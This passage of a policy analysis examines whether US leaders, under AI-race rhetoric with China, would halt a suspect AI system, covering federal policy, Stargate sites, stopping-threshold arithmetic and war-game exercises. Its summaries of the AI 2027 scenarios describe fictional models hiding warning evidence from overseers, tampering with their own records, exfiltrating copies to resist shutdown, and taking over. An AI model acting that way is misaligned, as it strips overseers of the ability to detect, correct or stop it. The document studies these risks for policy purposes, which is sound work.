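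*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, includes many of the statements that followed. It is a useful record of who said what, but it is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the race, because it is based largely on a paper that its author wrote with him and others.

Some early appeals to a race with China were about money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's annual request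 for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official standing in 2021. Many of its members came from the industry. It warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared, and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials had at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 they narrowed their focus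 to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration, believing the country was in a race, restricted China's access to advanced chips but did not limit AI compute in the United States.

A proposal for a domestic halt came in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Roussel and colleagues note that it gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The leading developers did not pause. Competition between laboratories, which the signatories blamed, may have been enough to prevent a pause even without competition from China.

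By 2024, the AI race was being described as a matter of survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

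Opponents of California's bill SB 1047 also used the race argument that year, in the case most relevant to a domestic shutdown. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release and keep the ability to shut them down completely. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but the campaign does not show that the race argument decided the veto.

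Some people who used the race argument also acknowledged the danger. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won Pentagon contracts while he warned Congress about China, later wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks. The paper warns that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

### A real contest or a dangerous fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than he and Cave did in 2018, calling the race a dangerous fiction. He argues, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story are in the West. Many of them stand to gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He and Kristy Loke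 write in The Wire China that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority. Arbel and Tokson also reject the race metaphor in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) and argue that the contest isn't worth running.

The motives of the people making a claim don't show that it is false. China did publish a plan to lead the world in AI, and the American commission had reason to take it seriously. Even the Transformer article accepts that some believers in the race have legitimate concerns.

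Much of this dispute comes from using the word "race" for two different contests. The 2017 plan is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI as a technology and an industry, but much weaker evidence of a winner-takes-all sprint to superintelligence. The difference matters to a leader deciding whether to stop a system. Losing ground in an industrial competition is a moderate loss that a country can make up later, so it would justify only a modest stopping threshold. A threshold of 40% requires something closer to the winner-takes-all story. Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Rendall and colleagues, worries that belief in this story could make it come true.

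### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the winner-takes-all story, if true, is a reason not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

War becomes more likely under these assumptions. An advantage is decisive only if it defeats the other side's nuclear deterrent, and a rival who sees that coming has a reason to attack data centers and chip plants before the system is finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that uses so much power and equipment. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but that would mean a very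 close race, leaving the United States no lead to use for safety work.

Losing control of an AI system also becomes both worse and more likely if the system can give one country a decisive advantage. A system that could overpower every army would, if uncontrolled, threaten the country that built it as much as any other. It would probably have to improve very fast to give one country that advantage, since rivals would otherwise keep up, and fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, which makes a coup easier.

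The argument limits how high a consistent leader can set the stopping threshold. Someone who fears Chinese superintelligence because it could overpower the United States should fear an uncontrolled American one at least as much, so V can't be greater than L. If both are 100, stopping has an economic cost of 1, and stopping raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 50%, the threshold is 46%. That is alarmingly high, but evidence could still reach it. For the threshold to be 100%, the leader would have to be 99% sure that stopping would give China the lead.

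Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational government might still go ahead. In their example, the United States builds its own system because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as bad.

Their way out is that China faces the same dangers. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when

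$$10q > 2q + (1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

A government would need only about an 11% chance that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice. This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the government would need better than even odds, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. People who favor racing generally believe something like this last case, because they expect the winner to keep control of what it builds.

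Trust would also require inspection. Katzke and Futerman thought inspection was feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies building the most capable models also sell them to the public and use similar chips for both kinds of work.

### What has changed since 2024

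The idea of a race with China already shaped federal policy under President Biden, especially the controls on chip exports. From January 2025, the Trump administration also used it as a reason to remove rules on AI at home. Some of Trump's advisers have since defined winning more mildly. David Sacks, who served as White House AI czar, defined it as the world running on American technology rather than China's, according to Transformer. By that definition, a short shutdown would set the United States back very little. But Trump himself has used the older idea of winning, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report.

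The danger is also closer now. In the 2013 model, disaster came after a team had built the first true AI, and the 2019 article in Foreign Affairs told readers they need not fear a robot uprising. Neither covered a system that was already running in an American data center and had begun to worry its own developer.

The rhetoric has not ruled out talks with Beijing either. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

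## AI dominance policy and Stargate, 2025 to 2026

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not name a rival. Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In the new order, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that were obstacles to AI dominance. If a change could not be made immediately, agencies had to grant every available exemption until it was.

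Officials carrying out this review had to ask whether a rule was an obstacle, but not whether the danger behind it was real. Revoking Biden's order also removed one way for a warning about a model to reach the White House even if its developer didn't want to disclose it.

### Vance's speech and the plan to win

Vice President JD Vance promoted the policy at an AI summit in Paris less than three weeks later. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. More than 60 nations at the summit, including China, signed a pledge to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, among other things. The United States refused to sign. Signing required little of China, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a dangerous system, but it doesn't fit the view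 that China rejects every restraint.

Near the end of the speech (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025), Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns remained but said the focus now had to be on opportunity. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, since the rules may mainly protect the company. That suspicion could matter a lot in a shutdown decision, because the first warning about a misaligned system would probably come from the company that built it, and a leader who shares Vance's view might mistake the warning for lobbying.

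In July 2025 the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". It compares the AI contest with the space race and treats victory as imperative, but the prize it describes is more modest. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The United States would not lose a contest of that kind by shutting down its AI compute for a short time.

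Most of the plan is about speed. The White House proposed exempting many data center projects from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them, and limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It also promised not to interfere with states' "prudent laws", but did not explain how it would distinguish these from burdensome ones.

### What the plan proposes for control

The plan describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood" and says that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes a model's behavior hard to predict, so the model is hard to use where lives are at stake.

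As a remedy, the White House recommended a research program under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods for controlling AI systems, and models' resistance to attempts to mislead them. The plan's passage on this research contains three recommendations, one of them for a hackathon, and no budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, overstated the research's role when it described it as central to the plan.

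In the plan, the White House also asked government experts to test frontier models for national security risks. It listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and security vulnerabilities as examples, but not systems that resist their own operators. The recommendations on AI incidents cover keeping critical services running when a system fails, and they don't identify anyone who could order a system off.

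Official policy therefore addressed the control problem even though it framed AI as a race. A president who ignored a warning could not claim that the government had believed these systems were predictable. But the plan called for studying control mainly so that AI could be used more widely in defense, and it gave officials no procedure for a shutdown.

### The Pentagon and "imperfect alignment"

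On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy. He wrote that the military had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

It is less clear what he meant by "alignment". He didn't define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used related words only for policies that match other policies. The sentence comes just after an instruction to measure adoption rates, in a paragraph about how fast the military adopts new tools. He may have meant AI systems that don't quite do what their users intend, or offices that haven't all agreed on a plan. The first reading is more natural in a document about AI. If that reading is right, a cabinet member has said in writing that a race justifies using imperfectly aligned AI systems.

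Even then, the sentence sets a general priority for military technology, not a rule for emergencies. It gives no probability, so a commander can't use it to decide whether a 1% or a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable. The memorandum does not forbid a commander from withdrawing a model that seems to be working against its users.

Hegseth's other instructions may have more effect than the famous sentence. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. His instructions also call for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. In a speech, Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", as reported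 in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

An officer who sees a troubling test result now has a reason to keep it to himself. This pressure comes from the head of the department and applies to the people who run the tests, so it is better evidence for the silence described earlier than newspaper columns accusing Senator Sanders of helping China. It doesn't show that anyone has withheld a result.

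### What Stargate is

The idea of an AI race with China also shaped how the government presented new data centers. On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle. Trump called it "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025).

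Stargate is a company that intends to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately and presented the project as a way to secure American leadership in AI and protect national security.

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX provided Stargate's initial equity. The American government was not a founding investor. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, according to AIwire's *Stargate Project Launches with $500B AI Investment Led by SoftBank and OpenAI* (2025). A president who wanted to stop a Stargate site would therefore have to deal with several private companies.

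The first site, in Abilene, Texas, is running. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it had 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power in November 2026. IT power is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other equipment. The estimate comes from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers, which draws on satellite images, company disclosures and regulatory filings. Epoch AI puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing data centers, and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

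The other American sites were further behind at the last report. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* covers the second Texas site, 20 kilometers from the first, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* gives planned capacity for several more. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) gives OpenAI's target for the Milam County and Lordstown sites.

| Site | Latest reported status | Power |
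|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Running (November 2026) | 824 MW of IT power |
| Shackelford, Texas | Under construction, no computers on (July 2026) | 1,400 MW of IT power projected |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Under construction (April 2026) | Up to 1,500 MW planned |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Under construction (April 2026) | More than 1,000 MW planned |
| Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio | Under construction (April 2026) | Up to 1,500 MW together by 2027 |

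A seventh site, which involves the utility WEC Energy, is targeted for completion in 2028. Epoch AI projects that the seven sites together will exceed 9,000 MW by 2029.

The $500 billion is still mostly a plan, and Abilene's estimated cost is about 6% of it. Stewart and Cottier thought in April that the companies had enough time to finish by 2029, but warned about financing, equipment and political opposition. OpenAI had already dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown had banned future data centers. Later that month, Epoch AI moved its estimated opening date for Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

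Stargate is also only part of American AI compute. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic passed 1,000 MW in March 2026, five times Stargate's capacity at the time. Powering down Abilene would hurt OpenAI badly, but the Indiana site would still be running for Anthropic, a rival American company.

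### How the buildout could make a stop harder

Trump publicly tied himself to Stargate, so an order to power down Abilene could look like an admission that he had celebrated something dangerous. He might refuse to give the order for this reason, but that is only an inference. The delays at Abilene and the dropped expansion don't test it, because they were commercial setbacks that needed no presidential decision. His reputation would matter much less if OpenAI quietly halted one run and kept the rest of the site working.

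The plan recommends providing federal land for data centers and speeding up permits. The effect on a shutdown is again an inference, and these policies could make one easier or harder. The government could use its leases to require a working emergency shutdown at any data center on federal land, but the White House did not propose this. Faster permits lead to more data centers, which give a model's copies more places to run, so a shutdown may have to cover more sites.

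In the 2025 plan, the White House wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier model to have access to one. It also urged the Pentagon to hand tasks over to AI permanently once the automation worked. Hegseth's memorandum then backed GenAI.mil, a service meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. As more of their work depends on these models, switching them off will become more disruptive. This will raise the stopping threshold even if no one's view of China changes.

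The plan also calls for agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to private computing in a national emergency. In a confrontation with China, a president might have to choose between shutting down a suspect facility and giving its capacity to the armed forces.

In his memorandum, Hegseth also told program managers to buy AI in modular form, so that they can quickly replace one component with another. That would make it easier for the government to withdraw a single model, because an agency that can switch suppliers in days would lose less. Modular software would help much less if the government powered down a facility that ran several agencies' systems, or paused the whole industry. There is good evidence that military and agency use of AI is spreading, but the claim that this would make a president refuse a shutdown remains an inference.

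The $31.2 billion already spent on Abilene is gone whether or not the computers run, so it doesn't belong in the formula for the stopping threshold. Only the losses a stop would add belong there, mainly the work the computers would have done. If the whole site loses its value evenly over five years, a month of disuse wastes about $520 million, and two weeks about $240 million. If a suspect run occupied a tenth of the site, halting it for two weeks would waste about $24 million. These sums leave out lost customers and any profit above the cost of the equipment, but they are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

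People often treat past spending as a reason to continue, and investors will lobby to protect the returns they expect. Both are reasonable predictions about Stargate, but neither has been tested yet, because no one has publicly proposed shutting down the Abilene site over a misaligned system.

### Abiri's claim that race rhetoric removes rules

The federal documents fit the pattern that Abiri described in 2025. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that race rhetoric turns an ordinary choice about regulation into a question of national survival. Lawmakers can reasonably disagree about how to test AI models, but if testing means losing to China, opposing it seems like the only patriotic choice. This rhetoric helps companies escape oversight and gives politicians a simple story.

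Much of the evidence comes from companies' March 2025 responses to a White House request for advice on its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. In July 2025, the White House recommended steering federal AI money away from states with rules it considered burdensome.

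The companies and the government used the same argument, but this sequence doesn't show who persuaded whom. Trump had adopted AI dominance as policy in January, before the companies wrote their letters, and Google welcomed his goal in its letter. The companies may have been telling the president what he already believed. They also asked for more than deregulation. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly, an ability a government would need before it could order a well-founded stop.

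Abiri finds a similar tendency in China. A draft of the country's 2023 rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a license in advance. The final version dropped that requirement, and Reuters judged it far less onerous, though the rules still included security assessments, compulsory algorithm filings and strict content controls. Abiri concedes that the evidence of motive is circumstantial, because Chinese officials make these decisions in private.

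China's leaders saw AI as a national contest but still kept the rules that mattered most to their own control. A government like that might drop a safety license to help its companies and still be ready to shut one of them down.

A bigger difference is that Abiri's paper is about standing rules, which apply to every developer for years, while a domestic shutdown order can apply to one system for a week. A government that has repealed its rules can still issue such orders, and may rely on them more because it has no routine way to catch problems early. It does lose the information the rules provided, such as the test results that Biden's order had required.

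### Congress and the states

Abiri cites a proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of Trump's main budget bill. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was less complete than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so at least one of the 99 still wanted to override the states. Others objected to the ban for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe, such as protecting children and artists. But if race framing were as hard to resist as Abiri suggests, the ban should have survived in some form, because its supporters had the China argument, a friendly president and a bill that Congress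 was eager to pass.

In March 2026 Trump's White House published a framework that again called for overriding state rules that impose "undue burdens", with an exception for child protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The newspaper noted that earlier attempts had met resistance from both parties.

Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI despite the argument that the United States must not fall behind China. The laws rely mainly on published safety plans, reports of serious incidents and, in Illinois, independent audits. The law in California, the largest of the three states, gives officials more information but leaves out the full-shutdown requirement from SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

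Abiri's claim therefore describes the White House in 2025 well, but not the rest of the American government. It fits the White House less well after September 2026, when Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies.

### The data center moratorium and the China reply

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, conflicted more directly with the framing of AI as a race with China. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 MW with certain high-power or liquid-cooled equipment. Projects already under construction would have to stop.

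The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. One condition is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release to ensure they don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The others concern workers' share of the gains, electricity bills, the climate, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. A dispute over electricity prices could therefore keep the ban in place even after Congress had settled the questions about misalignment.

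Opponents replied that the bill would be a gift to China, as Kimball put it. Kiss complained in The Washington Times that it would make technology wait for political approval, replacing the American habit of building first and fixing harms later. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Michael Rosen went further and suggested that Beijing was orchestrating opposition to data centers through Sanders. His main evidence was Sanders's public discussion with the two Chinese academics, which is very weak support for the charge. Local residents also had their own reasons for opposing data centers, including electricity bills.

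Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had anticipated the China objection. Their bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, so China would lose legal access to American chips unless it adopted such laws. China could still use chips it made itself or smuggled in, and Rosen cites a $2.5 billion American smuggling case. Kiss and Rosen didn't discuss the export ban, although it is the part of the bill that addresses their complaint.

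It is hard to say how much the China argument hurt the bill's chances. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected first over internet capacity, lost jobs, lost tax revenue and higher costs, and mentioned global competitiveness only later. A national construction ban would have faced powerful opponents even if China had no AI industry.

### Bans on building and orders to stop

New York restricted data centers despite warnings about China, which shows that the AI race does not always prevent such limits. On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul suspended permits for a year for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). She also ordered a study of their environmental impact and a plan to increase their benefits to local communities. The legislature had passed a bill in June to bar data centers of 20 MW or more, but it had not become law by early August.

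Her order deals with the effects of large buildings on their surroundings, not with what the computers inside might do. Like the Sanders bill, it lets existing data centers keep running. If that bill had become law in the summer of 2026, the unfinished buildings at Abilene would have stayed empty, but OpenAI could have kept running any model in the finished ones.

A construction ban and an order to stop a running system also do harm on different timescales. The ban takes nothing from current AI users at first, but it gives up future capacity, so it hurts the national lead more the longer it lasts. Customers notice an order to stop a running system within minutes, but the order can end as soon as investigators understand the problem.

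The politics differ too. Hochul could point to voters who worried about electricity and water and would see the benefit of a pause near their homes. A president who stopped a suspect AI run would be protecting people from a danger they couldn't see, based on evidence that might be secret. If the stop worked, no disaster would follow to show that it had been necessary.

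## What officials, exercise players and the public said they would do

In a May 2025 podcast interview, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice President Vance whether the American government could stop a dangerous AI. The exchange appears in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, a machine transcript of the episode.

Douthat asked first about jobs, and Vance was fairly relaxed, pointing out that the United States has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. He worried more about teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world without cybersecurity in which nobody's bank account is safe. He had also read a paper by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a recent guest on the podcast, who expected AI to end in disaster.

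Douthat then asked whether the government was capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He set aside the most extreme case and mentioned the arms race himself as a reason for doubt. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

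### What Vance's answer implies

Vance's answer is evidence for the weak version of the argument, that a race makes leaders slower to stop, and mild evidence against the strong version, that they never will. He left the question open, and the only obstacle he named was China. He could easily have given a flat no, since he had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three months earlier.

But Douthat asked about "a pause" without saying how large it would be. Vance assumed China would have to match it, so he was probably thinking of a pause across the whole industry. Halting one company's training run for two weeks would not require China's cooperation.

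To turn his fear into a stopping threshold, suppose he rates a Chinese lead at 90 and a catastrophe at 100, since enslavement is close to the worst outcome imaginable. Suppose also that a pause raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 50% if China carries on. With the same small economic cost as before, his threshold is 41%. But he asked whether China would carry on, rather than assuming it would. If he thought there was an even chance that China would pause too, leaving the race where it was, the average chance of a Chinese lead after an American pause would be 30%, and his threshold would fall to 21%. For a leader who thinks this way, learning what China would do could matter as much as learning more about the suspect system.

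Vance also told The Blaze that the United States was probably 12 months ahead of China, and maybe two years, in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He said that "six months is a lifetime" in AI, and that if China caught up, America might never have an edge again. Even so, a two-week halt would use up about 4% of a 12-month lead.

By late summer 2026, Vance sounded more uneasy, speaking of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI (Axios, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, 2026). This extends his earlier worry about people who treat chatbots as companions. It does not change his answer to Douthat's question, because someone can dislike AI companions and still refuse to pause the systems he thinks keep China behind.

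### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

The paper Vance had read, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about this same choice. In it, a leading American company, OpenBrain, has a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and hundreds of thousands of copies work inside the company. Some OpenBrain researchers suspect that the model is misaligned, and a memo about their suspicions causes a public outcry. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4.

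The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks. They argue that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that, because the entire project depends on it, continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover.

Opponents of a slowdown reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, suggests more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

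The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the misalignment, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader, frightened by his experts' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most of the American public favors talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while the president is winning, and he agrees. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to stay in control.

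In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The president also takes most of the trailing American companies' computing power and sells it to OpenBrain, so the United States gives up its best model but keeps its advantage in compute.

### The argument inside the story

The 6–4 vote is fictional. A scenario like this is an argument about how a decision could go, not evidence of how it would. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of the work guesswork, but they based it on research, interviews with experts and existing trends. The scenario also adds three points to the basic argument about race framing.

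A more limited stop may not be available. Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research, and OpenBrain is far ahead of other American companies, so halting this one model is nearly the same as halting the national effort. The lead over China is only two months, and a two-week halt would use up a quarter of it. The committee therefore can't choose a brief stop that gives up little of the lead, which even a leader who greatly fears China should readily order.

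People can also use the race as a reason not to stop, whether the US lead is small or large. In this story, the reason to continue in October is that the lead is too small to risk, but by November the lead has grown and the reason is winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States room for extra safety work, but the president in this story doesn't use the little extra room he has.

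The third concerns evidence. A leader with a high threshold for acting still acts, only later, if the warnings keep getting worse. In the race ending, the warnings stop getting worse because Agent-5 understands what would alarm the committee and prevents such evidence from appearing. If a misaligned system can do that, a two-month delay may become permanent, which would make the weak version of the argument almost as worrying as the strong one.

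Kokotajlo and colleagues had doubts about the happier ending. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They titled one appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Kokotajlo later admitted that the plot has a flaw because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real system at that level would probably find some way to resist.

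### A president who orders the shutdown

His admission appears in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group that produced *AI 2027*. In this version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind at the start of 2027. The scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent government and an Agent-4 that plans its escape.

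Before the main decision, four hospital patients die because a competitor's model removed a safety check from software that dispenses medicine, and the company immediately takes the model off the market. When a whistleblower leaks the warnings about Agent-4 in October 2027, the president orders tests, supervised by the Department of Energy, in which Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, check each other for misalignment.

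The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The experts conclude that if either model is misaligned, further training probably won't fix it, and developers would have to start again with a new model. White House officials fear losing the race to China, but they reason that neither country wins if the United States races ahead with a misaligned AI. They decide they can't let a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep running, and the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

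"More likely than not" refers to a 50% threshold for the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, not for the chance of a catastrophe. If a misaligned Agent-4 had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, a leader who stopped it at that threshold would be acting on a 25% risk of catastrophe. That is close to the 22% threshold in the earlier example, in which a leader thinks a Chinese lead is half as bad as a catastrophe and that stopping would bring the chance of that lead to 50%.

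The order comes too late to contain Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy and later spreads other copies around the world. In November the United States falls behind China for the first time, partly because of the shutdown and partly because the stolen model has helped DeepCent. The president responds by selling most of OpenBrain's computing power to the company that owns Elara-3.

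This president has an option that the committee in *AI 2027* lacked. Elara-3 is less capable than Agent-4, but it keeps running under strict controls, so the country loses ground but still has advanced AI. The scenario's author expects close competition to make each company more reluctant to slow down, which is plausible for a decision made inside a company. But a president may be more willing to stop one company's model when another American company has one that can partly replace it, because the country loses less.

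### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play roles and respond to an invented crisis. Exercises are better evidence of how people might act than scenarios are, because the players make the choices instead of an author. The designers still decide what goes wrong and how much the players know.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise at a symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025. Players represented US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, then saw signs of foreign interference, and then faced the possibility that China had achieved AGI, according to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). A June exercise used a similar scenario.

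This setup resembles the shutdown decision, because the players had incomplete evidence about an American system and a rival that might be pulling ahead. But the institute's accounts describe how prepared the players were and don't report whether any team switched the system off. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adds that the two exercises exposed a gap in people's knowledge of what a loss of control would lead to.

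Peter Huang, who took part in the game in April, said that "no plan, no manual" existed for any of its events. The lack of a plan would slow even a government that has no fear of China, because officials who don't know whom to call or what they may legally order will leave a system running while they find out.

### RAND's rogue AI agents

RAND has run hundreds of simulations on advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. Robot Insurgency is the scenario most relevant to a shutdown. In it, AI agents attack the United States, and nobody knows at first who is responsible.

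*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise that began in the spring of 2025. In each run, which lasted about two hours, a group of 11 to 14 people acted as the president's top national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

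The game opens after a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks, with no known motive.

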